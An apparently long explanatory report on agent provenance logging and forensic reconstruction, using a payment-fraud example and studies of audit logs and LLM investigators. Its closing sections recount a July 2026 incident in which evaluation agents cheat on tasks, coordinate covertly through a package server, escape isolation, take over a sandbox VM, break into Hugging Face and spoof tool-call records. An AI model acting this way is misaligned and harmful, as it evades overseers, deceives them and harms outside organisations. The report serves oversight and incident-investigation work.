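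The Aegis figure includes the time to send the call to the gate, classify it and check the policy, but there is no separate figure for signing. None of the figures accounts for the legitimate tasks that a gate blocks.

For an ordinary agent, most of these delays are small. Zheng and colleagues put a model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so an 8.3-millisecond check adds less than half a percent. Kernel labels add little delay partly because ActPlane stores each object's labels in 64 bits and merges two sets with one operation. Tracking influence through a model can add much more if it requires another model call, as NeuroTaint's removal test does, because one call could take longer than hundreds of Aegis checks.

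Attesting Omega's platform, model and agent one after another takes about 25 seconds. Omega therefore reuses the measurements of parts that stay the same and adds new ones for parts that change, such as the agent's input and output. But a saved measurement describes a component only as it was when measured. Bodea and colleagues assume that the component keeps behaving the same way, and they don't try to defend against someone compromising it afterward.

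Running the agents on protected hardware also slows them down. Omega took 36% longer per turn than ordinary containers and 7% longer than ordinary virtual machines, both of which used a GPU without confidential computing. These figures exclude the time spent computing measurements. The prototype also lacked the planned hardware barrier between the agents and the platform, although Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03%.

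### Computing digests for a whole folder

Agent-Warden and ActPlane don't compute digests of the files they track. A recorder that computes them must read every byte, so the work grows with the size of the folder.

Suppose a working folder holds 20,000 files, the most that K-Dense will compare, and they average 50 KB each, or 1 GB in total. If the computer can read and hash 1 GB per second, a full comparison adds about one second to every command. Over 200 commands, the delay adds up to more than three minutes. A slow disk could make it several times longer.

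K-Dense saves most of this time by keeping old digests and computing new ones only for files whose size or modification time has changed. If a command changes three files, the recorder reads about 150 KB instead of 1 GB. It still checks the size and modification time of all 20,000 files, but that is much faster than reading them. As described earlier, it misses an edit that changes neither the size nor the modification time.

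The company could narrow this gap without digesting everything after every command:

- **Compare another timestamp.** Linux also keeps a change time for each file, which ordinary programs can't set to a value of their choice. Restoring the modification time updates the change time.
- **Run a full comparison occasionally.** Once every 50 commands would average 0.02 seconds per command in this example. A hidden edit would then show up within 50 commands, though the recorder might not be able to tell which one made it.
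- **Always digest the files that a gate relies on.** At 1 GB per second, a 50 KB payments.csv takes 0.05 milliseconds.

The last measure is probably the most important. It adds almost no overhead, and it prevents a payment from being based on an outdated digest. It doesn't protect the rest of the history, because someone may have altered payee.csv before the second agent read it.

### How much detail to keep

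More detailed records can answer more questions, but they take more space and work. Wang and colleagues describe levels that range from a whole run to individual words. For the payment workflow, four are especially useful:

| Level | What the record might show | What the company could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | This run read a fraudulent website and made payments | Choose which runs to review |
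| File | payments.csv came from payee.csv and ledger.csv | Find the files that need rebuilding |
| Argument | The account number came from the web, and the amount from the ledger | Decide whether to allow a payment |
| Sentence | A sentence in a report relies on one line of an invoice | Check whether the invoice supports the sentence |

A session with 40 tool calls and five arguments per call needs one record when tracked by session, but 200 when tracked by argument. Tracking by sentence also requires a person or a model to judge whether the source supports each sentence.

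A log with many entries can still omit the useful information. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows that an agent called a database but leaves out the query and the data returned. An auditor can count the calls but can't reconstruct them. A company could save every argument passed to its payment tool and keep only file-level records for routine formatting scripts.

Full prompts can take up far more space than the files. An agent's harness usually sends the conversation so far with every model call, so saving each prompt in full stores the early messages many times. If the conversation grows by 10 KB per call, 100 prompts add up to about 50 MB, even though the final conversation is only 1 MB. The log can avoid this by storing each message once and listing which messages each prompt contained. When the harness summarizes the conversation, the log must also include the summary, because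 later prompts contain it instead of the original messages.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

A complete record of prompts and tool results copies whatever the agent reads. Wang and colleagues list confidential documents, passwords, tool arguments and long-term memories among the sensitive data it can contain. The payment company's log could include suppliers' bank details, a self-employed supplier's home address and a password that someone typed into a shell command.

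K-Dense keeps model providers' credentials in a protected file outside the project folder. Helper agents can use them without copying them into conversations or commands. But Brueckner and colleagues warn that the main agent can still read other credentials saved under the user's account. If it prints one, the credential may remain in the conversation history.

Combining sources in one log also creates an access problem. Under the earlier rule for combined data, only finance could read a log with the full contents of both ledger.csv and invoice.pdf, so the auditors could not read the record they are supposed to check.

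Several measures reduce the exposure, at different costs to later checks:

| Measure | Effect on privacy | What a later check loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before saving | The sensitive field never enters the log | Any check that needs the field |
| Access limits or encryption | Fewer people can read the contents | Independent checks by people without access |
| A digest in place of the content | The log doesn't display the content | The ability to read or search it, or to recover a lost file |
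| Deletion after a fixed period | The data is exposed for less time | Any check of the deleted records |

Redaction can make a rule impossible to evaluate. If payments above $10,000 require a manager's approval and the log omits the amount, an auditor can't determine whether a payment without approval broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable" and prove that one missing field is enough to cause it, however many events the log contains. The gate could save its verdict before removing the amount, but the auditor would have to trust that verdict.

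A digest preserves more, because an auditor who obtains a copy of invoice.pdf from the supplier can check whether the agent read that exact file. But a plain digest doesn't hide short or predictable values. A computer can quickly try all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, for example. The approval record shown earlier has this weakness because it contains a SHA-256 digest of the account number. An HMAC would prevent anyone without the secret key from guessing the number this way.

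Removing data after signing also invalidates the signature, because it no longer matches the record. Wang and colleagues suggest signing only the structure of a run, meaning its steps, links and order. This could reveal a deleted or reordered step without disclosing tool arguments, but not a changed account number. To cover the contents as well, the recorder could compute a separate digest for each field, adding a random value so that nobody can guess the contents from the digest, and sign the list of digests. The company could later withhold one field and its random value, and an auditor could still verify the others. The auditor would know that a field was missing but couldn't check any rule that depends on it.

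### When the recorder fails

A full disk, a crash or an unreachable signing service can stop the recorder. The company then has to choose between stopping its agents and letting them run without a complete record.

Stopping the agent when recording fails ensures that no action goes unrecorded. The kernel recorder by Bates and colleagues, for example, refuses any access that it can't log. But an attacker who fills the disk, or an ordinary fault, could then halt every payment. Letting the agent continue keeps the business running, but an attacker could disable the recorder and then act without being recorded.

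If a folder comparison fails in K-Dense, the agent continues and the log marks the step. If the background program restarts, any work in progress ends because that program also runs the agent, but completed history stays on disk. A recorder that runs separately could crash without stopping the agent, so the harness would need to check regularly that the recorder was still running.

A recorder can't log anything after it crashes. Nian and colleagues point out that when a phase is missing from a record, an auditor may not know whether it never happened or the recorder missed it. They suggest that marking the beginning and end of each phase could help. A beginning marker without an end marker would show that something was interrupted, but not whether a payment, for example, went through, so the company would have to ask the bank. If the recorder failed before writing the first marker, numbered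 tool calls from the harness could reveal the gap.

The choice can depend on the action. During an outage, the agents could keep reading invoices and preparing drafts, while the gate refused to send payments. Files written during the outage would get the lowest trust level, like any other file without a record. Once the recorder restarted, it could save those files' digests, but it couldn't recover which sources the agents had read. The second agent could rebuild payments.csv from recorded inputs before anyone released the money.

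### What the benchmarks leave out

A recorder can reduce its overhead by recording less. To judge whether 1% overhead is reasonable, the company would also need to know how many events and links the recorder misses. Current benchmarks can't provide a comparison of overhead and missed records.

Wang and colleagues cataloged 25 benchmark entries and found none that tests the complete provenance chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and claims to outside actions and recovery. Benchmarks for answers based on retrieved documents often label the evidence but include no tools or memory. Security benchmarks include attacks and tool calls but don't label which evidence supports each claim. None of the benchmarks measures whether a record helps someone repair damage, for example by finding and replacing every file made from a forged invoice.

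More tasks of the same kind wouldn't fill the gap. Researchers would need to publish runs that others can replay, with correct labels for the links between steps, files and claims. Wang and colleagues propose four measures, none of which has an agreed definition yet:

- **Trace completeness** is the share of events and links that the record contains. The missing ones are by definition absent from the record, so a separate reference harness would have to log everything for comparison.
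- **Dependency coverage** is the share of actual influences that the record identifies. Researchers can change one input at a time and replay the step. A run with 40 steps and ten possible inputs for each would need 400 replays. At five seconds each, that takes more than half an hour, even before repeating them to account for variation in the model's output.
- **Temporal consistency** concerns contradictions in time, such as a step that used a file after the record had marked the file invalid. Software can count these from the record alone.
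- **Provenance accuracy** is whether the recorded links are correct, and it is the hardest to define. If the second agent opened an old supplier list that it didn't need, one reviewer might count the list as a source of payments.csv and another might not.

For accuracy, Wang and colleagues consider accepting several valid graphs, giving more weight to links that more reviewers identified, or using the smallest graph that explains the output. The smallest graph could leave out a real source. If two invoices each contain the fraudster's account number, either one is enough to explain the payment, so the graph may include only one.

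## Reconstructing events after an incident

Suppose the forged invoice gets past every check, and the company finds out three weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. Someone then has to work out what happened from whatever evidence remains: files on disk, the agents' conversation logs, the bank's statement and the supplier's own copy of the invoice. This is forensic reconstruction, and it differs from recording on five points:

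| | Recording in advance | Forensic reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| When someone gathers the evidence | While the agents work | After the incident |
| Who produced it | A recorder that the company set up for this purpose | Any program, person or outside company that happened to keep something |
| Whether it can prevent harm | Yes, if a gate checks the record before the action | Not the original harm, though it may help to stop further payments |
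| Which questions it can answer | Those that the record's fields cover | Any that the surviving evidence bears on, including ones nobody foresaw |
| How sure its links are | Often observed directly, although influence inside a model stays uncertain | Mostly inferred |

The two methods overlap, because a good record is also the best evidence an investigator can have. Nian and colleagues fit both into a scheme with three stages:

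- **Detect**, before anyone runs the agents. A scan of the code could find that the payment tool keeps no log and has no approval step. It can't show what the agents will actually do.
- **Enforce**, while the agents run. A gate checks each action and saves a record of it. It covers only the actions that pass through it, and it usually identifies the agent that made a call but not everyone who delegated the task.
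- **Recover**, after the event. An investigator can combine evidence from several systems, but can't add a field that nobody saved or make an unprotected log trustworthy in retrospect.

Each stage was tested separately. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, so they are only indirect evidence that records are missing. In the test of the enforce stage, the Aegis gate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

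### When only the final text survives

The recover test covers a harder case, where the logs are gone and the auditor has only the text that a team of agents produced together. This can happen without an attack, for example when someone pastes an agent's report into an email.

The method puts a faint statistical pattern into each agent's choice of words, based on a key. An auditor with the register of keys moves a window along the text, scores each passage for these patterns, and looks for points where the author seems to change. With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The recovered passages overlapped the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%, and the recovered order of agents had a similarity score of 0.912 to 0.949.

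A test that removed every agent identifier gave much lower figures, 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so these results are no better than guessing if they measure plain accuracy. However, the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure was stricter.

This method of recovery takes a good deal of preparation, since the pattern has to be in the text from the start. It can't establish whether the agents followed a policy, and the tests didn't include an attacker trying to remove the pattern. I expect it to help little with payments.csv, because the pattern depends on the model having several acceptable words to choose from, and an agent copying an account number has no such choice.

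### What an agent leaves on disk

Most investigators will have more evidence than the final text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces that the OpenClaw harness leaves when someone uses it as a personal assistant.

Researchers first read an AI agent's source code to find out where it stores data. Then they installed the agent on a virtual machine, copied the whole disk, performed one action, and copied the disk again. A program listed every file created, deleted, renamed or changed between the two copies. After filtering out background activity, the researchers inspected the remaining files by hand. An investigator can use the resulting catalog to examine a real computer without repeating the experiment.

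| Trace | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls with their arguments and results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned |
| Settings file and its backups | Which model and permissions the agent had, and roughly when they changed |
| Memory files | Facts the agent had saved about the user and earlier work |
| Scheduled tasks and their logs | Actions that the agent took without a new request |
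| Folder of received files | Images, voice notes and documents that the user sent |
| Runtime logs | Start and end of each run and tool call |

When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so the contents stay on disk. But it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, usually the next time it starts. Investigators then can't check the transcript against the log for signs of tampering, such as a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript, which suggests that someone has edited the transcript.

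Transcripts can also preserve old versions of files. If the second agent read payee.csv on Monday and another program overwrote it on Tuesday, the transcript still contains the text the agent received, but it won't show which program overwrote the file.

### Tracing a payment back to a request

Each transcript entry has an identifier and names the entry before it. A tool's result also names the call it answers. If the third payment agent ran on OpenClaw, a simplified transcript might look like this:

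| Entry | Follows | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | User | A request to pay this month's suppliers |
| 2 | 1 | Model | Call A: read payments.csv |
| 3 | 2 | Tool | Result of call A: names, account numbers and amounts |
| 4 | 3 | Model | Call B: pay the first row |
| 5 | 4 | Tool | Result of call B: payment accepted |

The investigator starts at entry 5 and works backward. Call B made the payment, the account number was in the result of call A, and the sequence began with the user's request. To find out how the number got into payments.csv, the investigator has to trace back through the second agent's transcript, and then through the script and the first agent.

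When OpenClaw's main agent hands a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript lists the main agent's instructions under "user". Someone who reads only that transcript might conclude that a person ordered the payment. The investigator has to find the parent session, which OpenClaw normally records elsewhere. Scheduled tasks need similar care, because some run in the main conversation and others in their own session.

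Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into four groups: those the user directly requested, those the agent derived from an ambiguous request, those the agent started on its own, and those that can't be classified from the evidence. The fraudulent payment probably belongs in the second group, because the user asked the agent to "pay this month's suppliers" but never chose that account.

### Why running the model again does not settle the matter

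The transcript shows that the agent had the forged number before it paid, but not why it accepted the number. One might try giving the model the same request again. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically across runs, even when they fixed everything under their control. Given the same request for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check regularly. They identify three causes:

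- The model chooses its output partly at random.
- The harness builds the model's input from memory and project files, which change over time.
- Websites and other outside services may return something different.

OpenClaw also doesn't save the exact input it sent to the model, so an investigator has to approximate it from files that may have changed since.

Even with a perfect copy of the input, reruns would show only what the model tends to do. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster in 95 of 100 reruns with the "overdue" notice on the invoice, and in 5 of 100 without it. The notice makes payment much more likely, but the agent might still have made the original payment without it, and no number of reruns can rule that out.

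The model's written reasoning can help investigators reconstruct an incident, though it may leave out what shaped the answer. For many current models, the provider returns only a summary and keeps the full reasoning encrypted. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative.

### Correct answers without evidence

Investigators increasingly use language models to read these logs. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the evidence supports the models' findings, using 64 saved cases from AgentDojo's simulated bank. In each case, an agent had taken an action such as sending a transfer. The researchers had asked it to list its sources beforehand, using short identifiers such as "in-3".

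In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited the bill by its identifier, in-3. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then acted as investigators. They had to find the earlier records that contained the account number and identify which of those the agent had cited. An investigator can do the first part using the log alone, because the account number appears in the bill. The second part also requires the table that connects identifiers to records, because the log doesn't show that in-3 refers to the bill. The researchers withheld this table in half of the tests.

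Without the table, the right response in 28 of the 64 cases was to say that the evidence was insufficient. This is what the two models did in those 28 cases:

| Response | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, table | Luna, no table | Luna, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite answer that the evidence supports | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Correctly declined to answer | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Unsupported claim | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
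| Unsupported claim that matched the full record | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 cases, and in 22 of them the claims happened to be correct. It guessed at a missing link and reported the guess as a finding. Searching was not the problem, because Sonnet had found every record containing the account number in all 64 cases.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure whether the evidence supported an answer. Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number of definite answers that the evidence supported from 24 to 49. Comparing the answers of two models doesn't help much either, because without the table both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

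A guess that is right 22 times out of 26 is good enough for deciding which invoice to examine first, but the company needs the table if it wants to tell a supplier, an insurer or a court which document caused the payment. The harness already assigns the identifiers, so saving the table takes almost no extra work.

The models remained unreliable with the table, each giving 15 wrong or unsupported answers across the 64 cases. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up identifiers made no mistakes with or without the table. Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real logs lack them. The citations are declared links, so even with the table they don't show what influenced the agent.

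### The July 2026 incident

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They also got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions in its own investigation.

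OpenAI gives these dates for the attack and for its own discovery of it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
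| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that the two events are probably connected |

OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own a week after their last known actions at Hugging Face. For part of that week, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the attack without knowing that its own agents were the source.

Comparing evidence that the two companies held separately revealed the connection. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. These matches are inferred links, but coincidence is unlikely because several independent matches support the same conclusion.

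### Reading 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI then let three outside investigators spend six days on site. Two came from METR, an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI models, and one came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, reports that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

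The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This is far more evidence than most investigators can expect to have, but it still had several weaknesses.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and erased recent history. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the actions that wrote them. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

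The agents' names were another difficulty, because each agent chose its own and anyone could post under any name. The investigators weren't sure that a name always meant the same agent until they had enough transcripts to trace messages to their writers. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 had posted public keys by the end of July 13. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

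### Spoofed tool calls

The most serious weakness was that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had spoofed, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, and they wanted to be able to stage a legitimate solution. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer. As far as anyone can tell, the agents weren't trying to fool investigators. All the spoofing METR found was small in scale and easy to recognize, but METR points out that better spoofing would have been harder to find.

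OpenAI's and METR's accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The two may be describing different logs. Or the logging software may have accurately saved an output that was already false, in which case nobody changed a log, but the log would not help anyone determine which command ran.

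### The AI analyst

The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of the work.

The investigators found that the first analysis agent would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

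The analysis agents also made plainer errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the analyst was lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

An analyst could cite the location of the supporting entry for each claim, and an ordinary program could check that the entry exists and contains the quoted words, much as the program in Yun and colleagues' experiment did. This would catch invented evidence but not a charitable reading of real evidence, which is what happened with the malicious code change, so people would still have to read the important passages themselves.

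### What each method could have done

The incident is a strong argument for reconstruction. The attack crossed systems belonging to several organizations, and no single recorder could have covered them all. Hugging Face had never agreed with OpenAI on a record format, but its ordinary evidence still helped to identify the attacker. The message board also served as a record, although nobody had intended the folder names that made it up as evidence. A provenance record designed in June would probably not have included a field for joining an unauthorized message board.

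Reconstruction also covered earlier events that no one had understood at the time. OpenAI's investigation found that an agent had left a note asking others for a missing file as early as May 12. METR could ask why agents joined the attack only once people knew it had happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind them.

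But none of this work protected Hugging Face, because it began after the damage. Software that checked a record during the run might have protected it. OpenAI estimates that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. I would treat that estimate with some caution, because OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight. But it is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

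However, evidence is useful only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. A gate with a fixed rule could have stopped it without relying on their judgment, but someone would have had to write the rule first.

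### Which records would have shortened the investigation

Four fairly ordinary records would probably have saved the investigators time:

| Record kept in advance | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Outgoing connections, with the run that made each one | OpenAI could have searched for contact with Hugging Face on July 16 |
| A run identifier on every request to Artifactory, added by the infrastructure | Investigators could have matched messages to agents without relying on self-chosen names |
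| The exact time of every tool call | METR would not have had to estimate the order of events |
| A copy of each transcript entry, stored elsewhere as soon as it exists | Resets would not have erased recent history |

Of the four records, the connection log is the most likely to have shortened the week's delay. It would have been incomplete, because the agents sent some of their traffic through someone else's cloud computer, and the log would have shown only the first stop. But some requests came from OpenAI's own servers, and one match would have been enough reason to start asking questions. The other three records would mainly have helped METR later.

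All four would have to be kept where the agents could not reach them. On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. After that, no recorder inside the machine could be trusted, even one in the kernel. The connection log, for example, would have to come from network equipment outside the machine.

Hash chains and signatures on the transcripts could have shown whether anyone edited them later, a possibility METR could not entirely rule out. But they would not have exposed the spoofed tool calls, because the false output would have received a valid signature like any other. To catch those calls, investigators would have needed a second record of which commands actually ran, made outside the agents' control, to compare with the transcripts.

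More detailed explanations from the agents of their actions would not have helped much. The investigators already had the models' full reasoning, in which the models often said bluntly that they were cheating. But the investigators lacked enough time to read it and reliable ways to check their analyst's interpretation of it. They also could not test their explanations by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident.
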